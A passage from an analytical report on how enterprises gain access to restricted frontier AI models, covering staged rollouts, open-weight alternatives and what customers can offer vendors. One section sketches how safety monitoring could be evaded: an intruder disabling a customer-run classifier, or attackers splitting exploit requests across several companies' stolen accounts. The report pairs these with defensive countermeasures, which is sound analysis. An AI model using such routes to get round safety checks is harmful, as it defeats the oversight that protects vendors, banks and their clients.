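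The June order could add another expense. Forrester expects that vendors may have to check users' identities as banks do and collect data on the citizenship of their customers' employees. A company would then have to decide who may see this data and whether its foreign staff can keep doing the same work. If it took a model away from some of them, it could face discrimination claims. Giving everyone a weaker model would be simpler but would slow the whole team.

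### Staged rollouts inside the company

Enterprises also phase in models among their own staff. Business Quarter's *Barclays pushes Claude deeper into banking operations* (2026) reports that Barclays expects half of its developers to use Anthropic's coding tool by the end of 2026, and most of its software engineers to use it during 2027. The bank also uses Claude to modernise old systems, search internal documents and support client services.

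These are adoption targets, so they don't measure whether the tool has saved time or caused errors. A bank that rolls the tool out gradually can find out by comparing teams that have it with teams still waiting for it. The bank can also discover which requests the safeguards wrongly block before everybody depends on the tool, and limit the damage from a suspension by keeping some staff in practice with the old method.

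Barclays' plan is also a sign that the quarrel over Mythos may have had little effect on ordinary purchasing. In July, big British banks had no date for getting Anthropic's most capable model, but by October Barclays was expanding its use of the company's other products.

### Open-weight models and the Chinese alternative

A company that downloads an open-weight model can keep using it after a vendor or government withdraws access to a hosted one. It can also run the model on its own servers, so its data never reaches the vendor. Bristows notes that open models such as the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen often catch up with larger, closed models, usually several months later. That lag may not matter to a company that wants to summarise documents, but it could cancel the benefit for one trying to find software flaws before attackers do.

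Forrester warns that American enterprises using Chinese models would have a more direct concern about state access to their data. Running a model locally removes much of that concern but leaves a legal risk. In July, a White House official accused the Chinese company Moonshot of training its open-weight Kimi K3 on the outputs of Fable 5, and Bessent suggested that the US could sanction companies that misuse this technique, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*. A firm that adopted Kimi K3 to escape one American restriction might therefore run into another, and its lawyers might tell it to stop using the model even though it still had the file.

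Nvidia, Microsoft and others defended open models that month in a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). It argues that earlier open-source software created a shared foundation that companies and the US military now rely on. Nvidia has a commercial interest in the success of open models because it sells the chips on which many companies would run them.

Rees's advice and the letter show that people in business take the alternative seriously, but not how many companies have switched, or how many did so because of access restrictions rather than price. Reliable figures would be hard to collect, because a company can run a downloaded model without telling the developer.

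### What a customer can offer in return

A vendor restricts a capability because it can't tell defenders from attackers, so an enterprise that helps it do so has a good argument for looser safeguards. In June, OpenAI said it was working with enterprise customers on privacy-preserving detection, safety controls that customers operate themselves, and access based on the risk of a particular customer, user or task.

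| What the customer offers | What the vendor learns | What the customer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Verified identity | Who is using the model | Personal data about its staff |
| Logs | What they asked and what the model did | Confidential code, client data and details of unfixed flaws |
| Controls it runs itself | Only what the customer agrees to report | Money, staff time and some of the vendor's protection |

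Logs are the most useful of these to the vendor and the most dangerous to share. If a bank uses a model to look for weaknesses in its payment system, the log may list ways to break in and include client data that the bank has a duty to protect. PYMNTS's *Banks Hold the Data AI Labs Want, and the Upper Hand* (2026) reports that banks and other companies also fear that sharing what they know with AI developers could help train future competitors.

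Customer-run controls could avoid some of this. For example, the bank could run a safety classifier on its own servers, keep the full conversations there, and send the vendor only the number and type of alerts. If alerts about exploit writing jumped from two a week to 50, the vendor could ask the bank to investigate, or reduce the account's access until the bank had done so.

However, the vendor would have to trust the bank's count. An intruder who took over the bank's systems might switch off the classifier, and a careless bank might ignore it. Intrusion is a realistic concern, since The Next Web reports that unauthorised users got into Mythos through private channels soon after its limited launch. Regular audits would help, as would making the model stop when someone disables the classifier.

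An attack that runs through several customers would also be harder to spot. If a criminal group used stolen accounts at five companies to request one harmless-looking piece of an exploit through each, each company might see nothing wrong. A vendor could connect the requests if it had all the conversations, but probably not if it received only weekly totals. In that case it would need further information, such as encrypted fingerprints of suspicious code that it could compare across customers.

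How much a company has to reveal will also depend on its bargaining power. A large bank has data that AI developers want and a contract worth competing for, so it can insist on keeping its logs. A ten-person security firm will probably have to accept the vendor's standard data storage terms or do without the stronger model.
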